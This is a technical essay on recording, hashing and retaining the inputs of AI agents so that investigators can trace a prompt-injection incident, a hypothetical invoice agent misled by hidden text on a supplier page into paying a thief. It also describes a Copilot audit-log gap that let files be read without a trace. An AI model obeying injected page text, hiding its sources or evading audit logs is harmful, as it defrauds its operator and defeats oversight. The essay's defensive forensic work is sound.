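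Normally, if a user asked Copilot to summarise a file, the audit log showed that Copilot had accessed it. When Korman asked for a summary without a link to the file, Copilot supplied the summary and the log was empty. He found that this worked on any file, including those he had not previously accessed through Copilot. An employee planning to join a competitor could have used this method to read confidential documents without leaving the usual trace. A user could also do this by accident, which is how Korman found the problem.

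Korman reported the problem to Microsoft immediately. Microsoft changed the report's status to "reproducing" on 7 July, but by 10 July Copilot's behaviour had changed. On 2 August Microsoft told Korman that it would release a full fix on 17 August and that he could publish his findings on 18 August. It classified the flaw as "important" but declined to issue a CVE, a public identifier for a security vulnerability, because customers did not need to install an update. On 14 August it told him that it did not plan to tell customers about the problem. Korman later learned that Michael Bargury, who traced the attack on Cline in 2026, had found and disclosed the same problem a year before him.

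An outside test suggests that the fix worked. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* describes a prompt that asked Copilot to summarise a document without linking to the file or including it as a reference. The audit record listed the files Copilot had reviewed. The test covered only one kind of prompt, and fixing new entries does not restore old ones. Korman argues that any organisation that used Copilot before 18 August may have an incomplete log, but he had no way to count the missing entries across Microsoft's customers.

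Korman doesn't explain what caused the gap, but the symptoms suggest that the entry for a file depended on whether Copilot linked to it in the answer. Such a log is especially weak against prompt injection, because whoever writes a page can influence what the agent writes. The hidden text on the supplier's page could have included an instruction not to mention the page, and a log based on the agent's citations would then have omitted the source of the thief's account number.

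In a small test without any attack, rhyannonjoy, in *ChatGPT-interpreted vs Raw*, found that the model often overstated how many sources it had used, whereas a program could count the sources in the search tool's own list. The firm should record a file or page when the software retrieves it and again when it enters the context. Neither copy should depend on what the agent later cites.

### Recording from outside the agent

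The agent's own software is the easiest place to record the context, since it assembles every request to the model. It also has the step numbers and labels that connect a tool result to a later action. But a compromised agent may be able to change the log. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* warns that most agents use a simple log file that malicious skills or tools can overwrite. It recommends letting only the runtime, the software that runs the agent, write to the log, and using storage that either allows only additions or makes changes detectable. NIST, the US standards agency, has also called for logs that agent systems can't tamper with, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*.

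The agent's software can also call a separate recording program at set points, such as before it opens a file. Elastic, which makes search and security software, built such a program for the coding agent Cursor. Elastic's *13 million tool calls* describes a script of about 280 lines that records tool calls, shell commands, file access, and the start and end of sub-agents. In the two months after its rollout in May, the script logged more than 13 million events from over 1,100 machines.

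Elastic chose not to log file contents, prompts or model responses, partly so it could assure its engineers that nobody was reading their code or conversations. As a result, an injected agent would be visible "only through its actions". A hook can capture more if the agent's software passes it the tool results, but it can record only the events the software's maker exposes. At Elastic, a developer with administrator rights could also remove the hook, and the company treats missing events from an active machine as a warning sign.

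A proxy is a server that relays traffic between two systems. A proxy between the agent's software and the model provider can copy each request, including the context the operator supplies. A proxy between the software and the web can copy the raw responses. The agent can't alter these copies if it has no access to the proxy's storage. But the proxy must decrypt the traffic, and it can't read encrypted results from searches the provider runs. It may also lack the information needed to match a passage to the tool that supplied it.

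*NovaFabric* (2026), a recorder for agent runs, captures events at the agent's interfaces with the model, its tools and its files. This can capture local files that a network proxy would miss until their contents appeared in a request. The paper compares NovaFabric with other recorders using their public documentation, without measuring how well each one performs.

For the invoice agent, the strongest practical arrangement would be a proxy in front of the model provider, a copy of each raw response from the firm's fetch tool, and the agent software's own log for step numbers and bindings. If one record appeared incomplete, an investigator could compare it with the others. The agent shouldn't have permission to delete any of the three.

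### When the recorder fails

A recorder can fail while appearing to work. Elastic found that Cursor never ran the recording script if its path contained a space. Cursor also reads its hook settings only when it starts, so Elastic's deployment tools reported success on machines that would record nothing until someone restarted Cursor. After each software update, a firm can catch such failures by sending the agent to a test page with known hidden text and checking every stored copy for that text.

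Heavy traffic can also create gaps. OpenTelemetry's Python library allows 20 uploads in its queue by default and drops new ones when the queue is full. If the operator's upload hook causes an error, the library logs the error and lets the application continue. This is reasonable for performance monitoring, where one lost record seldom matters, but an investigator could lose the only copy of the supplier's page.

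The operator has to decide whether an agent may continue without its recorder. A system fails open if it continues and fails closed if it stops. Cursor fails open by default when a hook crashes, but an operator can configure a hook to block the action instead. Elastic considers failing open the correct default because it wanted to avoid disrupting its developers, who might otherwise uninstall the agent. It advises others to measure how often hooks fail.

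Failing open makes less sense for an agent that can send EUR 18,400 to a stranger. The firm could let the agent keep reading and summarising during a storage failure, as long as it saves copies on a local disk and logs any gap. Before running the payment tool, the software should check that the email, the PDF and the web page are all in storage. If one is missing, the software should hold the payment and alert the clerk. Some suppliers will wait longer to be paid, and an attacker who can crash the recorder can delay payments. The clerk therefore needs a way to check and pay an urgent invoice without the agent.

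## Keeping a full copy, a hash or a reference

The firm's software can check that a record of the email, the PDF and the web page is in storage before it releases a payment. The record might be a full copy of each item, a hash computed from it, or only a reference such as a web address or message ID. Hashes and references take little space and expose less of other people's material, but an investigator then has to rely on what someone else has kept.

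### What each form can prove

A hash function turns content of any length into a value of fixed length. The usual choice is SHA-256, whose output is usually written as 64 characters. The same bytes always give the same hash. Changing even one letter gives an unrelated value, so the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. No published method can recover a page from its SHA-256 hash or construct two different pages with the same hash. Archivists rely on these properties to check that a stored file has not changed, as Newman and Rife (2017) describe in a presentation on digital preservation.

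To use a hash, an investigator needs a file that somebody still has and that might be what the agent read. If the file's hash matches the recorded one, the file is identical to what the agent read for all practical purposes. If it doesn't, the two differ by at least one byte, but the hash doesn't show whether the difference is a comma or the whole page. Without such a file, the investigator can't search the content for an account number or read the words around it.

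Short values are an exception because people can guess them. An investigator who suspects that a hashed payment field held the thief's account number can hash that number and compare. An outsider with access to the log could do the same with every plausible amount or customer number. *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) therefore allows a keyed hash for such values, so that nobody can test a guess without the secret key. The firm then has to keep the key for its investigators.

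A reference is reliable only if the place it points to still holds what the agent read. A message ID in the firm's own mailbox will probably still lead to the original email, but the address of the supplier's page leads to whatever the supplier's server sends when someone opens it.

| Finding | Full copy | Hash | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The content reached the model | Yes, if the recorder copied the context | Only with a matching candidate | Something from that address did, wording unknown |
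| It arrived before the action | Yes, with the log's sequence numbers | Yes, with the log's sequence numbers | Yes, with the log's sequence numbers |
| It contains the value or instruction at issue | Yes, by searching and reading it | Only with a matching candidate | Only if the item is unchanged, which the reference can't show |
| The user's own request does not contain it | Yes, with a copy of the request | Only with a matching copy of the request | Only if the user's session still holds the request |
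| It came from an identified source | Only with the address as well | Only with the address as well | It names the source, but not what the source sent |
| It changed what the agent did | The investigator can rerun the agent with and without it | Only with a matching candidate | The investigator can rerun the agent only with what is there now |

If the firm keeps full copies, its investigator can quickly find the thief's account number in the web page, read the text around it and rerun the agent.

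With hashes alone, the investigator starts with the email and the PDF, which are still in the mailbox. Their hashes match the recorded ones, so these are the items the agent read, and neither contains the thief's number. That leaves the web page or a model error. The page's current hash differs from the recorded one, so the page has changed, but the investigator can't tell how. The supplier's hosting company might have a backup from the right week. But if the firm hashed only the text that its fetch tool extracted, the backup's HTML won't match until someone runs the same version of the tool on it. The firm should hash the raw response as well as the text in the context, because outsiders are more likely to have something that can be compared with the raw response.

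References alone could lead the investigator to the wrong answer. The message ID leads to a clean email, the attachment is clean, and the web address leads to a page that no longer contains the hidden text. An investigator who doesn't know that the page has changed could conclude that the inputs were clean and that the model made the number up. The firm might then replace the model and leave its agent open to the same attack.

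### How often references fail

A reference to a web page can fail through link rot, when the address no longer works, or content drift, when it leads to different content (definitions from the blog post *pew research on link rot*, 2024). Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* (2024) reports that 38% of pages that existed in 2013 were inaccessible a decade later. Of all the pages it sampled from 2013 to 2023, 25% were inaccessible by October 2023, 16% because only the page had gone and 9% because the whole site had. Most investigations begin less than a decade after the agent reads a page, so these figures probably overstate the risk of a dead link.

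Content drift is the greater danger for an investigator because the link still appears to work. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure* (2026) summarises two earlier studies. In one, the content behind more than 75% of web references in scholarly work had changed since it was cited. In the other, which looked at theses, the figure was about 50%.

Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, reports a much lower rate with a different measure. In October 2026 a simple download program visited the web sources cited for 6,156 claims, each with an evidence passage saved in 2023. It found:

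- 11.0% were dead;
- 36.4% failed in another way, for example because the site blocked the program;
- 12.2% returned a success code but not the page, sending a bot check, an error notice or an empty frame instead;
- 40.5% returned the page.

Of the retrieved pages whose 2023 passage had supported the claim, only 5.8% no longer supported it. The earlier studies counted changes to the content, whereas Zhang checked whether the page still supported one claim. A page can change in many places and still support a claim, but the fraud in the invoice case depended on one line. The low rate is also limited reassurance because the program could retrieve fewer than half the sources.

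Zhang's result also shows why a log entry with an address and a success code is weak evidence of what an agent read. Across all the pages in the study, 20.9% of responses with a success code lacked the page's main content. A language model sorted the responses, and a closer review of one part of the sample lowered the estimate for that part from 25.5% to 20.0%. When Zhang's program requested random addresses that did not exist, 13.1% of the sites that answered still returned a success code.

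An investigator who opens the address in a browser may also see a different page from the one the agent received. Zhang fetched the same addresses with the simple program and with an automated browser. Among pages that returned a success code to the program and their main content to the browser, 11.4% gave the program nothing usable. The browser failed to get the content of 6.5% of the pages that the program read successfully. Of all pages, 21.5% refused the program, but the browser received a success code from 43.5% of those. Many of these differences come from scripts that only a browser runs and from defences against bots.

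Some sites deliberately keep a separate version for machines. Zhang included 107 popular sites that send Markdown, a plain-text format convenient for language models, to any program that asks for it. This helps agents, but the text can differ from what a person sees. A malicious site can likewise show an injection only to agents.

Zhang's figures can't show how common such attacks are. Both of the study's clients identified themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser, so a site that detects agents by their declared name would have treated both as people. The categories also describe what content a reader could use, regardless of why the server sent it.

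### Hashes of pages that keep changing

A hash changes if any byte of the input changes, and many pages contain a clock, visitor code or advert that differs on every visit. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026), a study of which sites AI search engines cite, tested whether cited pages had changed by extracting their readable text once a day for nine days and hashing it with SHA-256. Most of the frequently cited sites kept the same hashes from one day to the next, but runnersworld.com, a source cited by the search engine Perplexity, showed a change at every check.

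The paper suggests access times, session codes or adverts as the likely cause. The researchers hashed extracted text, so any such element must have remained after extraction. They also counted a site as changed if even one of its cited pages had a new hash, so the result overstates how often a single page changed. Matching hashes rule out a change in the extracted text, but on a site like this one, an investigator can't tell from a mismatch whether the bank details changed.

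One remedy is to normalise the page before hashing it, which means removing the parts that change without affecting the meaning, such as timestamps, adverts and extra spaces. A match then shows only that two pages are the same after those removals, so an attacker can hide text in whatever the normalising software removes. If it removes text that visitors can't see, the supplier's clean page and the thief's version will have the same hash. The firm also has to keep the exact version of the software it used, because another version may remove different things.

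The firm can instead hash the page in parts, for example one paragraph at a time, so that a new advert changes only one hash. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) similarly hashes ranges of lines in computer code so that a program can recognise them after they move. But a backup that matches 39 of 40 paragraphs may differ in the one that gives the bank details. Separate hashes also lose the order of the paragraphs unless the firm records it, and a paragraph that contains only an account number is short enough for someone to guess and check against the hash.

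A similarity hash gives similar values for similar pages. Some versions estimate how many short word sequences two pages share, a measure that Zhang uses to recognise error pages. If A and B are the sets of three-word sequences in two pages, their similarity is

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

Suppose the supplier's page has 1,000 words and therefore 998 three-word sequences, none repeated. Replacing the account number changes three of them if the number counts as one word. The two versions then share 995 of 1,001 distinct sequences, a similarity of 99.4%. This score would help an investigator find an old version of the page among thousands of files, but not determine which account number the agent read.

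These methods are most useful when the firm keeps no copy. With a full copy, an investigator can compare the texts directly and decide afterwards which differences matter. The firm should still store an exact hash of each copy, because normalised and similarity hashes miss some alterations.

### Two proposals for an agent's log

Two proposals submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, differ on whether an agent's log should contain what the agent read. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log's records and requires a hash of every tool response. The proposal by Birkholz and colleagues puts the response itself in the record. Both proposals are individual drafts, which anyone may submit, and no IETF working group has adopted either. Each is in its second version, Sharif's dated 19 August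 2026 and the other 31 August.

Sharif argues for hashes mainly because they protect privacy. A firm can show an auditor a log of hashes without handing over customers' emails, although Sharif accepts that even a hash may count as personal data. Hashes also keep the records small. The draft recommends a limit of 64 kilobytes per record, which many web pages and invoices would exceed.

The draft's example, a transfer of GBP 500, shows the drawback. The log contains the name of the payment tool, the amount and the result of a sanctions check, but the payment's details appear only as a hash, so a reader can't see who received the money. The firm with the wrongly paid invoice could get the account number from its bank, reconstruct the payment request and see whether the hash matches, but it would need every field in exactly the original format. It could not reconstruct the supplier's page this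 way.

Birkholz and colleagues want people to be able to detect afterwards where an agent's behaviour departed from what they intended. Their format records each tool call and its result as separate entries linked by an identifier. In the invoice case, the result entry for step 4 would contain the hidden text. They also cite guidance from the payment card industry that logs should, where possible, let an auditor examine an AI system's inputs and reasoning.

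Their format doesn't guarantee that an investigator will find the page. It preserves what the tool returned, which may differ from what entered the agent's context if other software shortened or summarised it first. The draft also warns that tool results may contain personal data from databases or outside services, and it recommends letting operators redact records and leave out some types of entry. A firm could follow that recommendation and still have no copy of the text it needs.

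Full copies are also risky because, as Birkholz and colleagues point out, a malicious prompt preserved in a record may take effect again if another AI system processes it. An investigator who asks an AI assistant to summarise the stored page could expose the assistant to the thief's instruction. The assistant should have no payment tool or other means of acting on what it reads.

The case for keeping the tool results is stronger for the wrongly paid invoice, because investigators mainly need to know what instructions the page contained, and they can't recover those from a hash without a matching copy. Sharif's privacy concern is a good reason to keep the text out of a log that many people can open, but not to discard it.

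### Hashes in the log and copies in a store

Sharif's draft allows an operator that needs raw data for debugging to keep it in a separate system with its own access controls, linked to the log by record ID. The draft does not require this system, so an operator could comply without keeping any content. The invoice firm should require the separate system for any content that can lead to a payment.

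For the supplier's page, the event log would then contain:

- the step number and the label "in-4";
- the page's address and the time of retrieval;
- a hash of the raw response;
- a hash of the text placed in the context;
- the IDs of both full copies in the content store.

An auditor who only wants to know which tools the agent used can work from the log. An investigator with permission to open the store can retrieve the copies, hash them and compare the results with the hashes in the log. If someone has replaced a page with a harmless version, the hashes won't match. If someone has deleted it, the log still shows that the firm once had a copy and contains the hash that any replacement must match.

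The firm must record the hash and both store IDs at the moment of capture. If it adds them later by matching times and file names, it may connect the wrong page to step 4. It must also protect the log more strictly than the store, because someone who can change both can replace the page and its hash together. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) keeps the audit store logically separate from the agent, because an agent's records about itself can't settle a dispute with an outsider. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) goes further and has an independent evidence custodian register the operator's signed records.

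### Showing that nobody changed the record later

A hash chain makes changes to an event log easier to detect. Each record contains the hash of the record before it. In Sharif's draft, the rule is

prev_hash(N) = SHA-256(JCS(record N−1)),

where JCS is a standard way of writing structured data so that the same fields always produce the same bytes. Without such a rule, a harmless difference in spacing or field order would look like tampering.

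The last steps of the invoice run might produce this chain, with invented four-character values in place of full hashes:

| Record | Contents | Hash of the previous record | Hash of this record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Web page received, page hash 5d10 | None | a41c |
| 2 | Request to pay EUR 18,400 to the thief's account | a41c | 7be2 |
| 3 | Bank's confirmation received | 7be2 | 09df |

Suppose an employee wants to hide that the agent read a fraudulent page. The employee puts a clean page in the content store and changes the page hash in record 1 from 5d10 to c832. This changes the hash of record 1 to e65b, but record 2 still contains the old hash, a41c, so a checking program reports a break between the two records.

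The employee could repair the break by writing e65b into record 2. This would change record 2's hash, so the employee would also have to correct record 3. The chain would then be consistent again, but it would end in 3f97 instead of 09df. Only someone who kept 09df somewhere the employee couldn't reach could detect the change. The same is true if the employee alters or deletes only record 3, since no later record contains its hash.

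A digital signature makes this kind of rewriting harder. The recorder signs each record with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The employee can still calculate new hashes, but can't produce valid signatures without the private key. Birkholz and colleagues have the recorder sign only when the conversation ends or at set checkpoints, so until then someone with access could change the record without breaking a signature. Signatures also don't protect against changes by the firm, which controls the key and has an interest in the outcome.

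An outside timestamp solves much of that problem. The firm sends the final hash, 09df, to a timestamping authority, which returns a signed statement of the hash and the time. The authority never sees the page or the payment. Sharif estimates that a request takes 50 to 200 milliseconds and recommends grouping records to reduce the delay. If the firm gets the timestamp on the day of the payment, it can show that it did not write the record ten days later in response to the supplier's complaint. A timestamp from after the complaint would be of little use, because it would show only that the record existed by then.

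A dishonest firm could still prepare two chains on the day of the payment, have both timestamped and later produce whichever suits it. Toraman notes that a chain can't reveal this without an outside witness. One such witness is a transparency log, an independently run list that shows every reader the same history and lets its operator only add entries. If the firm must register each run there under a unique number, anyone reading the log can spot a second version of the run. Kuehlewind and Birkholz combine transparency logs with attestation, which is evidence of what software produced a record and how it was configured. Attestation could show that the firm's approved recorder wrote the record, provided nobody had compromised the system supplying the evidence.

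Signatures and timestamps also depend on algorithms that researchers may later break. A firm that keeps records for many years should get a new timestamp with a stronger algorithm while the old algorithm is still secure.

### Proving that the site sent the page

These protections apply to a record only from the moment the firm makes it. The firm could have invented the supplier's page, then hashed, signed and timestamped it the same afternoon, and every check would succeed. Toraman says that a signed receipt does not show that the recorded inputs were true or complete. A timestamping service doesn't prevent this kind of fabrication if it accepts only the content. Aturban, Nelson and Weigle (2017) found in *Difficulties of Timestamping Archived Web Pages* that the blockchain-based services of the time accepted text and images but could not fetch a page from its web address.

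A supplier that denies sending the hidden text therefore has a fair objection, and the firm needs evidence from someone else.

A web archive is the easiest place to look. Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) checked Pew's 5.4 million addresses against the Wayback Machine, its public archive of web pages. About 26% were dead. The archive had captured more than half of those, leaving about one address in ten with neither a live page nor an archived copy. Another 18% still worked but had no archived copy. The check counted captures from any date, but the firm needs one made between the thief's edit and the page's repair. The archive also has trouble capturing pages that rely heavily on scripts, block bots or require a login.

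The firm could ask the Wayback Machine to save a public page whenever its agent is about to use the page for a payment. The archive would make its own request, so it might receive a different version from the one the agent read. Asking also discloses which suppliers' pages the agent reads. If the archive captures the hidden text, the firm has strong evidence that the supplier's site was sending it at that time, but if the captured page is clean, the site may still have shown the text only to the agent.

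Archived pages need checking too, because what an archive displays can change. Aturban and colleagues set up a demonstration archive and saved a NASA page on carbon dioxide in July 2017. In August the saved page displayed a level of 406.31 parts per million, and in October it displayed 270.31. They built the archive to show what could go wrong, so the example is not evidence of how often this happens in real archives. Aturban, Klein and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web* that conventional hash functions are unsuitable for checking whether replayed pages have changed. An investigator who finds an archived page should download it, hash the download and keep the copy.

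Some sources can sign what they send, and many email systems already do, using a method called DKIM. It lets a recipient check that the sender's domain signed the message and that nobody has changed the signed parts. To run this check, the firm needs the original message with its technical headers, because the text in the agent's context isn't enough. It should check the signature on arrival and record the result, since domains replace their keys and an old key may be unavailable by the time of a dispute.

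An IETF standard called HTTP Message Signatures offers web servers something similar, but the firm can't assume that the supplier will sign its pages. A valid signature also wouldn't rule out tampering, since the thief could have added the hidden text before the server signed the page. It would still answer the supplier's objection by showing that the text came from a server with the supplier's key.

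Ordinary web encryption does not produce this kind of proof. When a connection starts, the supplier's site proves its identity with a certificate, then agrees with the firm's software on secret keys for the session. Because both hold the same keys, the firm could encrypt an invented page and present it as a recording.

Systems such as TLSNotary avoid this problem by adding an independent party, the notary, to the session. The firm's software and the notary each hold part of the secret that the firm would need to forge a reply. The firm has to commit to the encrypted reply before it obtains the missing part, and the notary signs that commitment. Later, the firm can reveal only the passage with the bank details and prove that it and the rest of the page came from the supplier's site.

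The firm has to set up a session proof before the agent fetches the page, because it can't create one afterwards. The proof slows the connection, and a notary that colludes with the firm can help it forge a session. It also proves only what the server sent, so the firm still needs its own record to show that the text reached the model. Session proofs are therefore hard to justify for every page, but they could be worthwhile for a page that is about to change where a large payment goes.

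The supplier's backups may also provide the firm's best corroboration. Suppose the firm obtained a timestamp for the hash of the raw response on the day of the payment, and a file in the supplier's backup from that week has the same hash. The firm could not have calculated that hash without having the page, so the match shows that it did not invent the text after the complaint. This works only if the server sends a stored file unchanged. If the server adds a session code to every response, the whole-page hashes will differ, and the investigator will have to compare the firm's full copy with the backup line by line.

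## How much to store, for how long, and who may open it

The storage needed to keep a full copy of the text an agent reads depends mainly on whether the recorder saves each item once or saves it again every time the agent's software sends it to the model.

### Storage volume and cost

The software normally sends the model the whole context at each step. If every step adds k kilobytes, the first request contains k, the second 2k and the last of n requests nk. A recorder that logs every full request therefore stores

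k + 2k + … + nk = k·n(n+1)/2.

A recorder that saves only the new material at each step stores k·n.

The invoice run had six steps. If each step adds 8 KB, storing every request in full takes 168 KB, because each request repeats the earlier material. Storing each item once takes 48 KB. Either amount is small, but for a 100-step run the figures are 40.4 MB and 0.8 MB. A firm that makes 10,000 of these 100-step runs a day and keeps the records for 180 days has to store 72.7 TB if it keeps full requests, or 1.44 TB if it keeps single copies.

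Raw pages and images add to this. The table below is based on the assumptions that ten of the 100 steps open a web page, that a page takes 100 KB as HTML, 500 KB as a screenshot and 2.5 MB with all its images and scripts, and that storage costs $0.02 per gigabyte a month. A firm would need to replace these illustrative round numbers with its own measurements and its supplier's current price.

| What the firm keeps | Per run | Over 180 days | Cost per month |
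|---|---|---|---|
| Each text item once | 0.8 MB | 1.44 TB | $29 |
| Every full text request | 40.4 MB | 72.7 TB | $1,454 |
| Raw HTML of ten pages | 1 MB | 1.8 TB | $36 |
| Screenshots of ten pages | 5 MB | 9 TB | $180 |
| Ten pages with all images and scripts | 25 MB | 45 TB | $900 |
| A screenshot at each of 100 steps, stored once | 50 MB | 90 TB | $1,800 |

The last row is for an agent that works from screenshots. If its software resent every earlier screenshot at each step and the recorder logged every request, the data would total about 4,500 TB and cost about $91,000 a month to store. The figures leave out backups and the charges for writing and reading data.

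Compression would reduce the text further, from 1.44 TB to 0.36 TB if it cut the text to a quarter of its size. Screenshots shrink much less because common image formats are already compressed. A firm also can't rely on compression to remove the repetition in full requests. The widely used gzip format only detects repeats within the last 32 KB, and after a few steps the previous copy of a page is further back than that.

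On these assumptions, a firm can keep the text and HTML from every run for about $65 a month. Only images and complete pages cost enough to justify storing them selectively.

### Storing each item once

The recorder names each item in the content store by its hash, so that it stores identical items only once. If the store already has an item with that name, the recorder only adds the hash to the event log. The firm's standing instructions and tool descriptions are the same in every run, so the recorder stores them once instead of 10,000 times a day. This method saves less space on raw pages that change on every visit.

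An investigator must be able to rebuild a complete request from the separate items, so the log must list their hashes in the order the software sent them. At 32 bytes per hash, a full list at every step would add 162 KB to a run of 100 steps. The recorder can avoid most of this by logging only what the software added, removed or replaced since the previous request.

The recorder should also log one hash of each complete request, which takes 3.2 KB for 100 steps, so that an investigator can check the rebuilt version against it. If the hashes differ, something is missing from the record, perhaps a label the software added or the point where it cut a page short. The firm should rebuild a few requests every day so that it can find missing pieces before a dispute arises.

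Deletion needs more care when runs share items. The run that paid the invoice and a run from last week may both depend on the same PDF, so the software can delete the PDF only when no remaining log entry points to it. A mistake in that rule could damage hundreds of records at once. Storing text is cheap enough that a second copy in a separate account is worth the extra $29 a month.

Many storage suppliers also offer cheaper tiers for data that customers rarely open, but retrieving the data may take hours and incur a fee. If the firm keeps its text for a year and the cheaper tier costs a tenth of the normal price, moving the text there after 90 days would cut the monthly cost from about $58 to about $19. That saving is hardly worth the trouble, but it would be significant for a firm with 90 TB of screenshots. Some suppliers bill small files as if they were a minimum size, so the firm should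 combine small items before moving them.

### Sampling or keeping everything briefly

If the firm kept a random 1% of its runs, it would have a 1% chance of still having the run that paid the thief. If the same page had deceived the agent in five runs, the chance of having at least one of them would be 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. The page would have to deceive the agent in 69 runs for that chance to reach 50%. A sample is useful for measuring something common, such as how often the fetch tool cuts pages short, but a 1% sample loses 99% of rare incidents. Sampling would save the firm less than $30 a month on text.

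When the volume of records is large enough to be a problem, the firm can keep everything for a limited period and keep a run's records for longer if there is an alert, a complaint or a high-stakes action.

Many alerts are false alarms. *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that AI-related alerts reaching security teams rose by 685% from February to June 2026. Of these, 94.1% were noise and 5.8% were genuine risks. If every alert preserved one run, the firm would keep about 17 runs for each genuine risk, or some 14 MB of text. That takes little storage, so the software should preserve the run immediately and let staff release it after reviewing the alert. If staff had to review the alert first, the run could be deleted before they got to it.

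Alerts also miss some incidents. The wrongly paid invoice might not have triggered an alert, because the agent used its normal payment tool for a payment that a clerk had requested. A complaint identifies the run, but only after somebody has noticed the harm.

The payment is a better trigger, because the software can detect at step 5 that the agent is about to send money and preserve the run then, before anyone suspects a problem. It should also preserve whatever the run depended on, including the sub-agents' contexts and the earlier run that produced any memory note the agent used.

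### Setting the retention periods

Suppose the agent pays the thief on 1 June and the firm deletes full copies after seven days. The firm deletes its copy of the supplier's page on 8 June, three days before the supplier asks about its money on 11 June.

To avoid this, the retention period R has to satisfy

R ≥ a + d + h,

where a is the age of the oldest relevant input when the agent acts, d is the delay before anyone notices the harm, and h is the time it takes to stop the deletion. The agent read the supplier's page during the same run, so a is zero. With a delay of ten days and two more to stop the deletion, the firm needs at least 12 days. If the agent had instead relied on a memory note from a page it read 60 days earlier, the firm would need 72.

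Ten days is also optimistic. A supplier with 60-day payment terms might not chase an invoice for two months, and an auditor might not find a wrong payment until the end of the year.

*AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, suggests keeping debugging logs for 7 to 14 days, operational logs that support incident investigations for 30 to 90 days, and compliance logs for one to seven years. Developers use tool results to find faults, so they could easily classify them as debugging data. The supplier's page might then be deleted before the complaint arrives. The firm should set the retention period according to what an investigator will need, whichever team created the log.

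The first version of Birkholz and colleagues' proposal, from February, compares the minimum retention periods in several sets of rules and recommends keeping agent records for at least 12 months. This matches the minimum in the payment card industry's security standard, which also requires the latest three months to be immediately available. It falls short of the 30 months required for cloud services used by the US government, 12 in active storage and 18 in cold storage.

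Most of these rules would not apply to an ordinary firm paying its suppliers. A reasonable schedule for the invoice firm would be:

| Material | Period | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Full copies from runs that only read or summarise | 90 days | Allows for late discovery and for most memory notes |
| Full copies from runs that pay, or change a supplier's details | 12 months | Covers the annual audit |
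| The source of a memory note | While the note is in use, plus 90 days | The note can affect an action at any time |
| Event log | As long as the longest-kept copy it points to | Without the log, nobody can connect a copy to a run |
| Anything relevant to an expected dispute | Until the dispute ends | The firm may have a legal duty to keep it |

These periods are a judgement, and a firm could reasonably extend the 12 months where customers or suppliers have several years to sue. But each extra year exposes more of other people's material if someone breaks into the store. Data protection law may also require the firm to shorten the periods, or to delete some material when a person asks.

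### The EU AI Act's logging rules

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, has logging rules for systems it classifies as high-risk. These include systems for tasks listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants or assessing people's creditworthiness, and certain safety components of products covered by the laws listed in Annex I. Annex III doesn't list paying suppliers' invoices, so the rules probably don't apply to the firm in the example, but they would apply to many agents that read CVs or loan applications.

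The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring by the provider after sale, and monitoring by the deployer during use. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation using the system, here the operator.

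Article 12 expressly requires input data in the log only for remote biometric identification, such as a system that compares faces in a crowd with a police database. Those logs must contain:

- the start and end of each use;
- the database the system searched;
- the input data that led to a match;
- the people who verified the result.

Even here, the rule covers only inputs that produced a match. If the system wrongly failed to recognise someone, Article 12 does not expressly require the log to include the image.

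The Act's definition of input data is much broader than this one use of it. As reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the definition covers data "provided to or directly acquired by an AI system" from which the system produces an output. This includes a web page that an agent fetches. The lawmakers could have used the term in the general logging rule to cover an agent's external inputs, but they did not.

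Still, the general rule arguably requires providers to record some inputs, because a provider may be unable to identify a risky situation without them. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, takes this view, linking the rule to finding the inputs that cause unwanted behaviour. This is the more sensible reading for an agent exposed to prompt injection. But the Act refers to "events", and a provider could argue that an entry with only an address and a hash records the event of reading a page. More detailed standards might settle the question, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only a standard on quality management has appeared.

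Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19*, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep them with the records that financial services law already requires. Article 26 sets the same six-month minimum for deployers and requires them to ensure that input data is relevant and sufficiently representative, to the extent that they control it. This second duty covers the quality of the data and does not oblige a deployer to store it. A firm also has little control over what a supplier's website sends.

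These rules do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The regulation left the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26 unchanged.

A system on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Replacing an agent's underlying model might count as such a change, so a firm that expects to update its agent after that date would be unwise to rely on the exemption. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

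### Preserving records for a dispute

Once a firm expects a legal dispute, a legal hold may override its normal retention periods. The hold is an instruction to stop deleting material that may be relevant. In US federal courts, parties must preserve such material once they reasonably anticipate a lawsuit. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a party loses electronic records because it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve them, and the records cannot be replaced. The judge may then order measures to repair the harm to the other side. If the party meant to deprive the other side of the records, the judge may presume that they were unfavourable to that party or decide the case against it.

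Once litigation is in prospect, lawyers in England must tell clients to preserve documents, including electronic ones that a retention policy would otherwise delete. Much of continental Europe has no equally broad duty before a lawsuit, but courts there may still draw conclusions against a party that destroyed evidence.

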